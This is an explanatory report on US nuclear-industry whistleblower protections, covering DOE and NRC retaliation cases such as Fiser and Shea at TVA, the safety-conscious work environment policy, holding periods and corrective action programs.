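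DOE's own complaint program gives contractor employees 90 days to file, half the time OSHA allows, but applies the same burdens of proof (Department of Energy 2026, May decision). An investigator from DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals looks into the complaint, and then a judge from the same office holds a hearing. The program also protects workers who refuse dangerous work, if they first ask the contractor to remove the danger (Department of Energy 2026, August decision).

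Jon Sharpe used this program after United Cleanup Oak Ridge (UCOR), which cleans up DOE's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, fired him in October 2022. He had managed electrical safety for the company. He filed his complaint on January 18, 2023, alleging that UCOR had fired him for a protected disclosure (Department of Energy, 2024). The office denied it 14 months later (Department of Energy, *In the Matter of Jon B. Sharpe*, 2024), and he appealed two weeks after that.

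### Recent cases

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, fired the nuclear engineer Beth Wetzel in October 2018, accusing her of insubordination for speaking negatively about a supervisor. The Labor Department decided that she had properly raised safety concerns and given honest testimony in an internal investigation. It ordered TVA to reinstate her and pay her more than $200,000 in back pay, damages and legal fees, according to AP's *Labor Dept*. News of the order came in January 2020, and TVA said it would appeal. The Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Wetzel was the fourth member of TVA's nuclear oversight staff in a year to allege retaliation for raising safety concerns.

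Zuckerman Law mentions an OSHA award of similar size, $260,000, to a whistleblower at Wolf Creek who had reported that contractors buried emergency water pipes under too little soil. These awards made the news or a law firm chose to advertise them, so they are weak evidence of what a typical complaint is worth or how often workers win.

In September 2026 a longtime employee of the Fermi 2 plant in Michigan sued DTE Electric in federal court. He alleges that the company forced him out because he had reported discrepancies in safety data to upper management and human resources (Smiley, 2026). No court has yet ruled on his allegation. If he brings the claim under Section 211, it will rest on the protection for internal reports that Congress added in 1992.

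Another case against UCOR arose under the National Labor Relations Act. On October 29, 2026, an NLRB judge, Christal Key, found that the company had unlawfully disciplined, transferred, suspended and fired employees. Bureaucracy Times' *DOE Celebrated Its Nuclear Cleanup Contractor's Safety Record* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes her decision. In October 2022 Patricia Sexton, an equipment operator at the Oak Ridge landfills, complained at a meeting between several workers and UCOR's president that the landfill had no water truck available to keep down the dust. She also said she would stop filling in the company's voluntary safety cards if managers kept ignoring the problems that workers reported on them.

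Two days later, without interviewing her, UCOR gave her a last-chance written warning for refusing to follow safety protocols. She had never been in trouble before. The judge ruled that the warning was illegal because Sexton and her coworkers had a right to complain together about their working conditions. Under Section 211 she would have had to show that her complaint was about nuclear safety, which might have been difficult because it was about dust and safety cards. But she would not have had to show that UCOR was hostile to her complaint.

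The judge did not find that UCOR had falsified safety records or broken nuclear safety rules. DOE had praised the company's safety record nine days before the ruling. The praise and the ruling could both be right, since a site can have few accidents while its managers punish people for complaining. The ruling is not final. According to the docket in the NLRB's *United Cleanup Oak Ridge LLC* (2023), one of the charges against the company dates from April 2023, and the case took three and a half years from then to reach the Board.

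## How the NRC penalizes companies and managers for retaliation

The NRC cannot get the technician her job or her overtime back, but it can punish those responsible, for example by fining the company or banning a manager from nuclear work. Its case does not depend on the outcome of her Labor Department complaint. The NRC tried to fine the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) even though Gary Fiser, a chemistry manager there, had settled his retaliation complaint at the Labor Department.

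### A rule for companies and a rule for individuals

The NRC forbids retaliation under 10 CFR 50.7. As under Section 211, the employer must have taken adverse action "because" of protected activity, but under 50.7 the agency's staff must prove it. When the staff charged TVA in 2020, they alleged that it had acted "at least in part" because of protected activity. Fiser's case was largely about how small a part is enough for a violation. An employer may still fire or discipline a worker who has raised a concern, but only for legitimate reasons.

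Other sections apply the same prohibition to other kinds of nuclear licensees. On March 30, 2026, the NRC amended one of them, *Employee protection* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The section now lists protected activity under part 53, the agency's new licensing rules for advanced reactors.

The NRC can fine a licensee, or even take away its license, for a contractor's retaliation. A rule that took effect in December 2007 clarified that the NRC can also fine contractors and subcontractors directly (NRC, 2007). Sometimes the licensee instigates the retaliation, as at the St. Lucie plant in Florida, where a Florida Power & Light vice president, Tom Summers, canceled a contract worker's assignment partly because the worker had entered a concern in the corrective action program. According to Nuclear Employer Alert, a law firm's newsletter, the NRC fined the utility and treated the contractor,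 Framatome, more leniently. The agency took into account the utility's influence over Framatome's managers and that Framatome had quickly found the worker another job, though not an equal one.

The NRC also cited Summers personally under section 50.5, its rule on deliberate misconduct by individuals, which requires the staff to prove more than section 50.7 does. A licensing board, one of the panels that hear NRC cases, explained the difference in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2020). A company breaks section 50.7 if a reasonable person could infer from the evidence that protected activity influenced its decision, but a manager breaks section 50.5 only if he knew that his action would put the licensee in violation. Carelessness is not enough, and neither is knowing that the rule exists. When the NRC adopted section 50.5 in 1991, it expected to find deliberate misconduct in "a very few significant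 or egregious cases".

### From allegation to hearing

Suppose the technician tells the NRC that the contractor cut her overtime because of her condition report. If she and the contractor do not settle through mediation, the NRC's Office of Investigations can interview the people involved and collect documents. An investigation can take most of a year. The office's investigation of Joseph Shea, a TVA vice president, ran from April 2019 to January 2020.

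If the evidence suggests retaliation, the enforcement staff send a letter describing an apparent violation to the company and any manager they suspect. The NRC sent Shea such a letter on March 2, 2020. Recipients can respond at an enforcement conference before the staff decide, as Shea did that June. A company may instead choose mediation with the NRC. If the two agree on corrective steps, such as training for managers, the agency writes them into a legally binding confirmatory order.

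NRC staff can issue a notice of violation and, in serious cases, propose a fine. The company answers in writing, and the staff then drop the fine, reduce it or impose it by order. A company that objects to the order can demand a hearing before a licensing board, which makes its own judgment of the evidence and can lower the fine but not raise it. Either side can ask the Commission, the appointed members who lead the agency, to review the result.

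The size of the fine depends on the violation's severity level, from I, the worst, to IV. In retaliation cases, the level depends heavily on the rank of the manager responsible. George Wilson, then director of the NRC's Office of Enforcement, explained the rules in a letter to TVA that quoted the agency's Enforcement Policy (Wilson (2021), in *TVA*). If a site vice president or other executive played a significant part, the violation is Level II, however mild the adverse action. If the manager was a mid-level or senior plant manager and the action was relatively mild, such as verbal counseling, it is Level III. An aggravating factor such as deliberate misconduct can raise the level.

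So the technician's case would be more serious for the contractor if an executive had cut her overtime than if her foreman had done it, although she would have lost the same $7,200 either way. This makes some sense, because an executive has authority over far more workers than a foreman.

### Gary Fiser and the meaning of "because"

Between 1991 and 1993 Fiser raised concerns about chemistry work at TVA's Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. He questioned whether the company had properly fixed a problem with its radiation monitor settings. He also disagreed with the site vice president about an NRC requirement to analyze samples within three hours after an accident. In 1993 he filed a complaint with the Labor Department and, with two colleagues, wrote to a US senator that TVA was discouraging employees from raising safety issues. He filed a second Labor Department complaint in June 1996.

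TVA was reorganizing at the time, eliminating or changing the jobs of thousands of employees. That summer it made Fiser compete for a job as chemistry program manager at Sequoyah and gave the job to someone else. According to the NRC staff, a Sequoyah manager on the selection panel had told at least one other member that Fiser was a whistleblower. TVA said it had made its choice for business reasons.

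The NRC (2000) proposed a fine of $110,000, the most the law then allowed for a single violation, and sent notices of violation to two TVA managers. TVA demanded a hearing, which took 25 days. In 2003 the licensing board ruled two to one that TVA had retaliated, but it cut the fine to $44,000. The majority thought that Fiser's performance had played a large part in TVA's decision, and that in 1996 TVA had not had fair notice that the NRC would punish an action motivated only partly by protected activity.

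The Commission reviewed the decision in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2004). This was only the second retaliation case the agency had tried on the merits. The first, the Callaway dispute over William Smart, did not involve a fine.

TVA and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, wanted the Commission to use the ordinary case law on employment discrimination, under which the employee's side must ultimately prove that the company's stated reason was a pretext. They pointed out that when the NRC updated section 50.7 in 1993, it had copied Congress's longer list of protected acts but not the new burdens of proof. The Commission replied that section 50.7 prohibits conduct without specifying how to prove it, so it was natural to use Section 211's two burdens of proof, with the NRC staff taking the worker's place.

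TVA also argued that a contributing factor had to be decisive, meaning that Fiser would have got the job if he had kept quiet. The Commission rejected this. Congress had put the phrase "contributing factor" into other whistleblower laws because it thought courts were demanding too much of workers, and courts had since read it to cover any factor that "tends to affect in any way" the outcome. The licensing board was therefore right to ask whether Fiser's complaints had played some role.

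The Commission still requires evidence that would let a reasonable person infer that the protected activity influenced the decision to some degree. It is not enough that a manager knew about the activity, or that its effect was like "a drop of water into the ocean".

The Commission then ruled for TVA on the point that mattered most to the fine, holding that a company can defend itself in NRC cases by proving that it would have taken the same action anyway. The licensing board had never considered whether TVA could prove this about its decision to pass over Fiser, because it thought the question affected only an employee's compensation. The Commission reasoned that without this defense, a company's right to discipline people for legitimate reasons would mean little. It called the evidence of retaliation "less than overwhelming", canceled the fine and sent the case back.

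The Commission also rejected the protected acts that the staff had added to the case after issuing the notice of violation, including the letter to the senator, because TVA had a right to know the charges in advance. That left the Labor Department complaint of 1993 and the two chemistry concerns. All three were about three years old or more when TVA chose someone else, which made it harder to argue that they had caused that choice.

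The Commission also decided that helping to solve a problem somebody else has reported is not protected activity. But an engineer on a repair team is protected if she tells her managers that the repair won't work or reports a new problem she finds along the way. The Commission quoted former NRC chairman Ivan Selin on workers who turn out to be mistaken. He thought people with "dumb ideas" deserved protection too.

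The NRC set up a new licensing board to reconsider the case. It is unclear how that board ruled, but later boards have relied on the Commission's 2004 reading of the law, including in the agency's next big case against TVA.

### Joseph Shea and Erin Henderson

In the second dispute, each side accused the other of retaliation. In March 2018 Erin Henderson, TVA's director of corporate nuclear licensing, complained to Shea, her supervisor, that five employees were harassing and undermining her. One was Michael McBrearty, who worked in licensing at Sequoyah. She thought he was targeting her because she had prompted an investigation into whether he was too close to another employee. Another was Beth Wetzel, the engineer whom the Labor Department later ordered TVA to reinstate. In a few of her complaints, Henderson also suggested that McBrearty and Wetzel might have prompted NRC inspections, which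 would have been protected activity.

TVA gave the investigation to one of its own lawyers. In May he concluded that McBrearty had harassed Henderson and retaliated against her, and TVA put McBrearty on leave with full pay. He resigned 83 days later to take another job.

Wetzel had emailed Shea that Henderson had a "longstanding pattern of using TVA processes as punitive and retaliatory tools." The lawyer found some of Wetzel's criticisms unsubstantiated and others too vague to investigate, and thought she had repeated them to the point of disrespect. Other TVA lawyers recommended firing her for harassing Henderson.

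Shea took the proposal to an executive review board, an internal panel that checks proposed discipline for signs of retaliation. Such panels typically include a senior vice president and representatives of human resources, the legal department and the ECP. The panel explicitly considered whether protected activity had contributed to the proposal and decided it had not. In October 2018, TVA put Wetzel on paid leave and offered her an agreement to leave without blame. News reports later gave that month as the date of her firing. She signed the agreement in December, withdrew her signature six days later, and lost her job on January 14, 2019.

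The NRC staff believed the legal investigation and the review panel were a "cover" for punishing two people who had complained of a chilled work environment. On August 24, 2020, the staff proposed to fine TVA, sent Henderson a notice of violation for deliberate misconduct, and banned Shea from NRC-licensed work for five years. The ban, published as the NRC's *In the Matter of Joseph Shea*, took effect immediately, before any hearing. That day, TVA moved Shea from his position as vice president for nuclear technology innovation to one unrelated to its licensed work.

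The staff finalized the fine at $606,942 in October. They grouped the four charges against TVA into two problems, one concerning McBrearty and the other Wetzel.

| Charge | What the staff called retaliation | Severity at first | Severity from February 2021 | Licensing board's ruling, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Henderson's complaint about McBrearty, and TVA's investigation of him | II | III | Dismissed |
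| 2 | McBrearty's paid leave | II | II | Dismissed |
| 3 | Henderson's complaint about Wetzel, and the investigation, leave and firing that followed | II | III | Dismissed |
| 4 | Wetzel's paid leave and firing | I | II | Leave dismissed; firing to go to a hearing |

The case against Shea failed first. He asked a licensing board to lift the ban until his hearing, and the board agreed in November 2020. The staff admitted they had no direct evidence of his intent. They argued that he knew the rules and Wetzel's complaints, but the board wanted evidence that he knew he was doing something wrong. TVA's lawyers and the review panel had both told him that he could fire her, which supported his claim that he thought he was acting properly. The Commission unanimously upheld the board's decision on January 15, 2021. A week later the staff withdrew Shea's ban and the notice to Henderson.

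The staff then lowered the severity of three of the charges against TVA, but a legal cap kept the fine the same. As Wilson explained, the base fine for a Level II problem was $240,000, and the staff doubled it to $480,000 because they gave TVA no credit for finding and correcting the problem on its own. The fine for a Level I problem would have been $600,000. Both amounts exceeded the legal cap of $303,471 for a violation lasting a single day, so TVA owed $606,942 for the two problems with or without the finding of deliberate misconduct.

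TVA asked for a ruling on the remaining charges without a full hearing. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2021), a different licensing board dismissed the first three charges and part of the fourth. It held that a colleague's complaint, an investigation and paid leave are not adverse actions, because none of them had changed McBrearty's or Wetzel's pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment. The board therefore did not have to decide anyone's motives.

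The staff had argued that the test should be whether an action would discourage a reasonable worker from raising concerns. The board answered that this test comes from a different law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Title VII has one provision against discrimination and a broader one against retaliation, and the Supreme Court has applied the test only to the broader one. Section 211 is worded almost exactly like the narrower provision. The board also noted that federal appeals courts had consistently held that paid leave alone is not an adverse action, though the board accepted that a very slow investigation might turn leave into one.

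The board's reading of the statute is careful but leaves a gap in protection. If a company sends someone home for 83 days after she has complained to the NRC, her coworkers may well keep their own concerns to themselves, whether or not the company keeps paying her. In 2004 the Commission said that preventing this effect on coworkers was one of its goals. The 2021 ruling came from a licensing board, not the Commission, so a later board could disagree.

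Only the charge over Wetzel's firing was left to try. The board thought the staff had so far produced "scant evidence" that TVA had fired her for protected activity, but it found enough doubt about the facts to require a hearing. Five days later, the NRC withdrew that charge and the whole fine in its *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021), giving no reason except that it had reviewed the board's order. The board then closed the case.

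So no NRC judge ever decided why TVA fired Wetzel, though the Labor Department had found in her favor.

### Too weak or too strict

Critics can point out that contested NRC fines seldom stand. In 1996 the agency proposed an $80,000 fine against TVA for not rehiring a former inspector at Sequoyah and Watts Bar, but withdrew it after a federal appeals court sided with TVA (NRC, 1998). Counting the two cases above, the agency withdrew two of these three fines against TVA, and the Commission canceled the third, at least for a time.

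These contested cases probably make the NRC look weaker than it is, because they leave out most of those in which its evidence was strong. A company that accepts a fine or agrees to a confirmatory order never reaches a hearing, and a company with a good defense is more likely to contest the penalty. In 2004 the Commission counted two other retaliation cases that had settled after hearings began.

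The complaint that the fines are too small is harder to answer. TVA runs seven reactors, and the $606,942 total was only about three times what the Labor Department ordered it to pay Wetzel. Retaliation by executives is supposed to bring larger fines, but the cap made the fines equal at the two highest severity levels. Defenders can reply that a public finding of retaliation embarrasses a company and invites closer inspection, and that managers fear for their careers more than for the company's money. Shea's experience supports the second point, since he lost his position before he had a hearing. But he lost it over an accusation that the NRC staff later dropped, so the sanction that probably frightens managers most can also do the most damage when the NRC is wrong.

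The industry complains that managers become afraid to discipline anyone who has ever raised a concern. TVA argued that the 2020 charges would discourage employees from reporting harassment and would protect people who used safety channels as a weapon. Henderson's case best supports this complaint. She did not decide to put McBrearty or Wetzel on leave, as the staff acknowledged, and TVA's lawyer had upheld her complaint against McBrearty. The NRC still publicly cited her for deliberate misconduct and took five months to withdraw the notice.

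Under the law as the NRC's judges have since explained it, a manager in her position should be safer. An employee's complaint about a colleague is not an adverse action, and a person must know that the conduct is wrong to violate section 50.5. A company that fires someone who has raised concerns can still defend itself, especially if it kept good records and treated other employees the same way. The Commission wanted to leave employers room to remove people who are "ineffective on the job or unneeded in the workplace". But the company must prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, and one appeals court remarked that this was "not by accident". A cautious manager might reasonably put up with poor work from someone who has called the NRC to avoid years of litigation.

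Employers may now try to reopen the question of causation. The wording the Commission borrowed in 2004 closely resembles the jury instruction that led to Trevor Murray losing his verdict against UBS in 2025. The agency would have a good answer, since the Commission also required evidence that protected activity had actually influenced the decision. But the Commission admitted at the time that courts disagreed about how much proof of causation was necessary, and it left the point to later cases.

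## What the NRC means by a safety-conscious work environment

Penalties for retaliation come after a worker has spoken up, but the NRC also wants workers to speak up in the first place. Its May 1996 policy statement describes the workplace it expects, and briefly defines a safety-conscious work environment as one in which employees feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. NRC staff shorten the name to SCWE, pronounced "skwee".

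The agency also uses a longer description from the same statement. In it, managers encourage employees to raise concerns, and they review those concerns promptly, rank them by their potential importance for safety, resolve them and give timely feedback. This adds what the company does with concerns to the short definition, which is about what workers feel.

### Retaliation, safety culture and job satisfaction

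Suppose a mechanic files four condition reports in a year about a valve that sticks. Each time, the company closes the report without repairing the valve or telling him why. He stops reporting it, and the other mechanics on his shift stop reporting things too. Nobody has retaliated against them, and they could truthfully say that they do not fear their managers, but the plant still fails the longer description. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) acknowledges that people's willingness to raise concerns also depends on how well the company resolves them.

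Workers may also keep quiet because they wrongly believe that a colleague suffered retaliation. If the contractor fired the technician for a good reason unrelated to the weld and can prove it, she loses her case, but her coworkers know only that she reported a weld and then lost her job. Lieberman, Greeves and colleagues (1994), in *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation*, thought that the perception of discrimination might matter more than whether it had happened. The 1996 statement therefore suggests that, as far as privacy allows, managers tell the other workers that they reviewed the firing, explain why it was not retaliation, and say that they still want to hear concerns.

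A company can also break the NRC's rule against retaliation while its work environment is generally good. If a foreman cuts someone's overtime for filing a report, the company may have broken the rule. But if the site vice president restores the overtime the same week, the rest of the crew may go on reporting as before.

Safety culture is an organization's shared commitment to put safety ahead of competing goals. The NRC treats willingness to raise concerns as one part of it, though the staff wrote in 2005 that people often confused the two. Safety culture also includes following procedures and making cautious decisions. If workers report every worn pump and managers thank them but keep the pumps running to avoid losing output, the workers may feel free to speak, but the plant has a poor safety culture. The two ideas overlap, because workers whose reports never lead to repairs will probably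 stop making them.

A safety-conscious work environment is different from job satisfaction. The 1996 statement covers only concerns about matters the NRC regulates, such as plant operations and radiation protection. A crew that hates its shift schedule is still doing what the NRC wants if it reports every defect. Contented workers can fall short, for example by not reporting a bad weld because they like their foreman and don't want to disrupt his schedule.

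### From the 1993 review to the 1996 policy

In July 1993, after people had questioned how well the NRC protected workers who brought it concerns, the agency set up a review team under James Lieberman, its director of enforcement. The team consulted NRC offices, other agencies, licensees, the public and people who had raised concerns with the NRC. According to NRC (1999), those who had raised concerns feared that staff would reveal their names, and complained that the agency told them little, took too long and handed their concerns to the licensees to investigate.

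The team made 47 recommendations in January 1994. It thought companies had to develop a good environment from within and that the NRC could not create one through prescriptive requirements, so it recommended a policy statement. It also wanted Congress to raise the maximum fine for retaliation from $100,000 to $500,000, but NRC reviewers later decided that an increase was unnecessary.

In February 1995, the NRC published a draft policy statement, which drew 28 comments (NRC, 1995). Taylor (1996), in *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry*, summarized them for the Commission. Industry commenters thought the draft was too prescriptive, and their objections included its emphasis on ECPs. The National Nuclear Safety Network argued that the NRC would not need a policy statement if it strictly enforced its rules. It wanted automatic sanctions for retaliation, like those for workers found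 unfit for duty. The NRC staff replied that a drug test gives a clear result, while a retaliation case nearly always depends on circumstantial evidence.

In Thomas Saporito's case, the Secretary of Labor had just upheld workers' right to go straight to the NRC. NRC chairman Ivan Selin had responded for the Commission that licensees should be the main channel for safety issues. The draft accordingly told workers that going to the NRC would not normally relieve them of their duty to tell their employer too, and the Labor Department objected to this passage. The draft made exceptions for workers who reasonably expected retaliation or believed that managers might destroy evidence, but a worried employee would have had to judge whether her fears were reasonable enough.

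The staff deleted the passage. In the final statement, the Commission still expects workers normally to tell their employer before or when they go to the NRC, but does not require it. It also warns companies that it will look closely at any punishment of a worker who went to the NRC first. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) had asked the agency to notify the licensee whenever a worker reported a concern. The staff refused because they sometimes need to protect a worker's identity or an investigation.

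Most of the other changes gave companies more discretion.

| Subject | 1995 draft | 1996 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Quality-conscious environment" | "Safety-conscious environment" |
| Channels outside line management | Important for licensees to provide | May help, but each licensee decides |
| Senior managers' role when a worker alleges retaliation | Become directly involved | Make sure the right managers review the case |
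| Steps to oversee contractors | Commission expects licensees to take them | Licensees should consider taking them |
| Workers who go to the NRC | Normally have a duty to tell the employer too | Expected, but not required, to tell the employer too |

### What the policy asks of a company

Under the NRC's 1996 policy statement, a licensee that receives a technician's report of a missing weld record should review it promptly, deal with it before less important problems even if she has annoyed people by raising it, and tell her what it decided. The Commission suggested training supervisors, partly because they may see a worker who goes over their heads as a "problem employee".

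The Commission also wants workers to have a route outside line management to raise concerns that is "accessible, credible, and effective". An ECP is one option. A licensee deciding whether it needs one can consider how many people it employs, how complex and hazardous its work is, and how often workers have complained to it or the NRC. A company with a handful of employees and one manager may not need a separate office.

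The technician works for a contractor, but the licensee is still responsible for whether she feels free to speak. The Commission suggested that licensees make sure their contractors know the rules and tell workers how to raise concerns, including with the NRC. It also suggested that licensees be able to get a contractor's reports on alleged retaliation and investigate for themselves if necessary. Licensees can write these terms into the contract. When the NRC decides whether to penalize a licensee for a contractor's retaliation, it considers whether the licensee's oversight was reasonable, so a licensee that has audited the contractor is in a better position than one that has not.

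### The holding period

In a holding period, an employer continues the pay and benefits of a worker who alleges retaliation while the dispute is reviewed. The employer can return her to her old job, give her another one, or put her on paid leave. The 1996 statement presents holding periods as voluntary for both sides.

The NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment* (1997) was a proposal that would have let the agency order some licensees to adopt the practice. Under the proposal, the company would pay the worker until it had investigated and told her its final decision, and for two more weeks so that she could file a complaint with the Labor Department. If she filed, the payments would continue until the department's investigators reached a finding.

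The technician lost her job on June 4, 2025, and filed her complaint on June 16. If OSHA finished on time, on July 16, a holding period would have given her six weeks' pay. At $40 an hour for a 40-hour week, that is $9,600, which she could keep even if OSHA ruled against her. Without a holding period, she would get nothing from the contractor until the judge ruled in June 2026.

But the payments would stop when OSHA issued its finding, even if the finding was in her favor, and she would then have to wait almost 11 months for the judge. NRC staff drafted legislation to close this gap by making reinstatement effective as soon as the Labor Department's investigators found retaliation, but under current law she still has to wait for a judge.

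The NRC argued for holding periods mainly because other workers may keep quiet if they see a colleague lose her income while she fights her case. The company might also save money by avoiding litigation. NEI answered that the practice would encourage baseless complaints and discourage workers from settling early. The NRC accepted that some workers might abuse the practice, and that companies might find it unfair to pay people they thought they had rightly fired.

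Paid leave can be part of a remedy if the worker agrees to it, although NRC staff called it retaliation when TVA imposed it on Michael McBrearty. Under the 1997 proposal, keeping a worker out of her old job would not count as further retaliation if she had agreed to the arrangement, kept her pay and benefits, and got the job back if the Labor Department ruled for her.

### The binding rule that the NRC proposed and withdrew

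The holding period was part of a larger plan to turn the 1996 expectation into a requirement. Less than a year after publishing the policy statement, the NRC thought that some licensees were not meeting its expectations. Its evidence was a review of the Millstone plant in Connecticut and industry-wide data on allegations. In February 1997 it asked for comments on draft language stating that licensees "shall establish and maintain" a safety-conscious work environment.

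The draft also listed warning signs, such as findings of retaliation or a rise in allegations to the NRC while fewer workers used the company's ECP. If the NRC's executive director decided that a licensee had failed, the agency could order it to set up an ECP, survey its workers, create an independent oversight group or adopt a holding period. It could also fine the licensee.

The NRC argued that such a rule would not affect well-run companies, because the detailed requirements would apply only to those that failed. It also expected fewer legal challenges, since companies would be less likely to think an order arbitrary if the agency had published its standard responses in advance. Above all, it hoped companies would notice their own problems earlier, because it thought stopping a decline was much easier than winning back workers' trust afterwards.

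Almost all of the 31 comments opposed the plan. *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments* (Callan, 1997) records NEI's objection that the NRC would be making subjective judgments. NEI argued that if the NRC wrongly found that a plant had a bad environment, workers might start to believe that their managers treated concerns unfairly, which would damage the environment the plan was meant to protect. NEI also thought that the NRC had no authority to order holding periods.

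The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the industry, also opposed the plan. It thought the 1996 statement was enough if the NRC enforced its existing rules rigorously and consistently. Only one commenter, a local of the electrical workers' union, supported the proposal as written. It thought the existing regulations were inadequate.

The Commission dropped the plan in *Safety-Conscious Work Environment; Withdrawal of Proposal* (1998). It wanted to respond to each case individually and thought it already had the tools, including orders, fines, extra inspections and chilling effect letters, which publicly tell a company that its workers may be reluctant to speak up.

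Joseph Callan, the NRC's executive director, had admitted in a footnote to his paper that a safety-conscious work environment "is not an enforceable requirement". The NRC can take enforcement action only against the results of not having one, such as retaliation or a failure to identify defects. At the plant with the sticking valve, an inspector could cite the company for not fixing the valve, but he would have to find the defects that the mechanics had stopped reporting himself before he could cite the company for them.

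The rule would have let the NRC act earlier in a case like this. It would have changed less for a plant already in serious trouble, because the NRC had ordered Millstone to set up independent oversight in October 1996 without such a rule. The NRC would also have had to prove that a licensee lacked something the agency itself called "highly subjective" to evaluate. That makes the industry's objection strong against fining companies on this basis, but weaker against requiring surveys.

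### The training petition and the 2005 guidance

David Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked for a narrower rule in August 1999. His petition, PRM-30-62, would have required licensees to train their managers in the employee protection rules, so that no manager could escape punishment for deliberate misconduct by claiming not to know the law. It would not have required a safety-conscious work environment.

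The NRC denied the petition in April 2004 after receiving 153 comment letters. It reasoned that a manager's training would not be enough to prove that he had retaliated deliberately. The licensing board's ruling for Joseph Shea later supported this point. But training might prevent retaliation by managers who misunderstand the law, whether or not it helps the NRC punish them. The Commission accepted that training was useful and told its staff to recommend it in guidance.

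NEI opposed even the guidance. Charles Dugger, an NEI vice president, warned in *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2004) that inspectors would treat it as a standard. He also quoted a 2002 speech in which Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, called it a "paradox" that regulating safety culture might lead companies to settle for the NRC's minimum and stop looking for better ideas of their own. Another commenter wanted the NRC to make every plant follow the guidance, but the NRC staff replied that its guidance documents cannot impose requirements.

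The NRC issued the guidance in August 2005 as Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-18. It recommends that companies let workers report concerns during working hours, and treat it as a mitigating factor when workers report their own mistakes. It also suggests interviewing departing workers, who may mention problems they were afraid to raise before.

Before disciplining a worker, managers can check whether she has raised a concern, whether they know about it and whether it influenced the proposed discipline. They can also check whether the punishment fits the company's normal practice and whether her supervisor seems in an unusual hurry. If the action is legitimate but coworkers might see it as retaliation, the company can postpone it or explain it to them. The NRC still brought charges against TVA after a similar check in Beth Wetzel's case. An earlier draft of the guidance would have had senior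 managers review every punishment more severe than an oral reprimand, but the staff removed this provision after the industry objected.

The evidence for these practices is limited. NRC staff drew them from inspections of troubled programs, reviews of successful ones and conversations with people in the industry. The staff first called them "best practices", but a commenter argued that nobody had objectively shown they worked. The NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2004) records that the staff then changed the title. In the final version, they said the practices had been effective "in some situations" and might achieve nothing without further effort by managers.

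The NRC staff promised not to use the guidance to assess plants, and said they would keep looking at allegations and inspection findings. Companies are "expected, although not required by regulation," to maintain a safety-conscious work environment.

DOE reached a similar position on its own sites. Hanford Challenge, a Seattle group concerned with DOE's Hanford site, petitioned the department in August 2009 to adopt a version of the NRC's policy as a regulation, according to Safety+Health's *DOE denies petition to establish 'safety-conscious' rule*. DOE (2010) refused, agreeing with most commenters that its existing protections made the rule unnecessary. That reasoning applies better to workers who fear punishment than to those who, like the mechanics, have stopped reporting because nothing gets fixed.

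The NRC's Safety Culture Policy Statement of June 2011 lists the freedom to raise concerns among the traits of a positive safety culture, but it did not make the expectation a rule either. The NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* page, last reviewed in December 2025, still refers companies to the 1996 statement and the 2005 guidance.

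## Condition reports and the corrective action program

The NRC's advice on work environments is not binding, but nuclear companies must fix the problems that workers find. Criterion XVI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the quality assurance requirements for nuclear plants, requires licensees to promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", such as malfunctions, defective equipment and deviations. If a condition is significant, the licensee must also determine its cause, act to prevent a repetition, and report the condition, its cause and the corrective action to the appropriate managers.

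Appendix B, adopted in 1970, does not mention condition reports or specify who may file one. Licensees developed corrective action programs to meet its requirements. Other NRC rules, including those on workers' fitness for duty and plant security, now rely on the same programs.

### The low threshold

Plants generally ask workers to report anything that looks wrong, however small, and leave others to judge how much it matters. A technician can see that a weld record is missing, but she may not know whether the pipe cools the reactor or an office. This low threshold lets her report the problem without knowing which, and without accusing anyone.

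Reports of minor problems can also reveal a pattern. One missing weld record may be a misfiled page, but a dozen missing from the same contractor would suggest that the contractor does not check its welds. NRC inspectors therefore look at whether licensees identify problems "at an appropriate threshold".

### From entry to closure

Procedures and names differ between companies, but most reports follow a similar path. The technician files hers on March 5, 2025, and enters what she found, where and when. Appendix B requires qualified welders and procedures, and it requires inspection records to identify the inspector and the result. If the pipe has a safety function, the missing record is a condition adverse to quality even if the weld is sound.

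The same day, a senior operator in the control room reads the report and considers whether the equipment can still do its safety job and whether the company has to notify the NRC. Because the contractor is still replacing the pipe, the operator can keep that system out of service until someone resolves the question. If the pipe were in use, he might have to declare the system inoperable, which can set a deadline for repairing it or shutting down the reactor.

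A screening committee, usually managers from several departments, then reviews the new reports, typically every working day, and gives each one a significance level and an owner. Criterion XVI separates only significant conditions from the rest, but plants often use more levels, including one for problems unrelated to safety, such as a broken office chair. The committee would probably rank one missing record low and assign it to the welding engineers with a due date. It would rank the report much higher if someone had forged a record.

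The significance level determines how thoroughly the company investigates the cause. For one lost page, the owner may just ask the contractor what happened. For a more serious problem, someone might write a short evaluation of the likely cause. For a significant condition, a team typically does a root cause analysis, interviewing people, reconstructing the events and asking why earlier checks did not catch the problem.

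The owner then has to resolve the weld issue. If he orders a new inspection, someone other than the welder has to do it, and if the weld fails, the contractor may have to cut it out and redo it. The owner records what he did, a supervisor approves it, and the report closes. Some plants close a report once they have issued a work order for the repair, so a report can be closed before the repair is finished.

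Finally, staff code the report by type and look for repeats. If the missing record is the contractor's third in a month, they can write a new condition report about the pattern.

### Volume and fear

A plant with one reactor can produce thousands of reports a year. In 2001, Davis-Besse in Ohio reached report number 1,191 by May 2 and number 2,012 by about early August, according to the *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002) that its licensee, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), sent to the NRC. If the plant numbered its reports in order, it was writing around 3,500 a year, or nearly ten a day. At a site with 700 workers, that would be five reports per worker each year.

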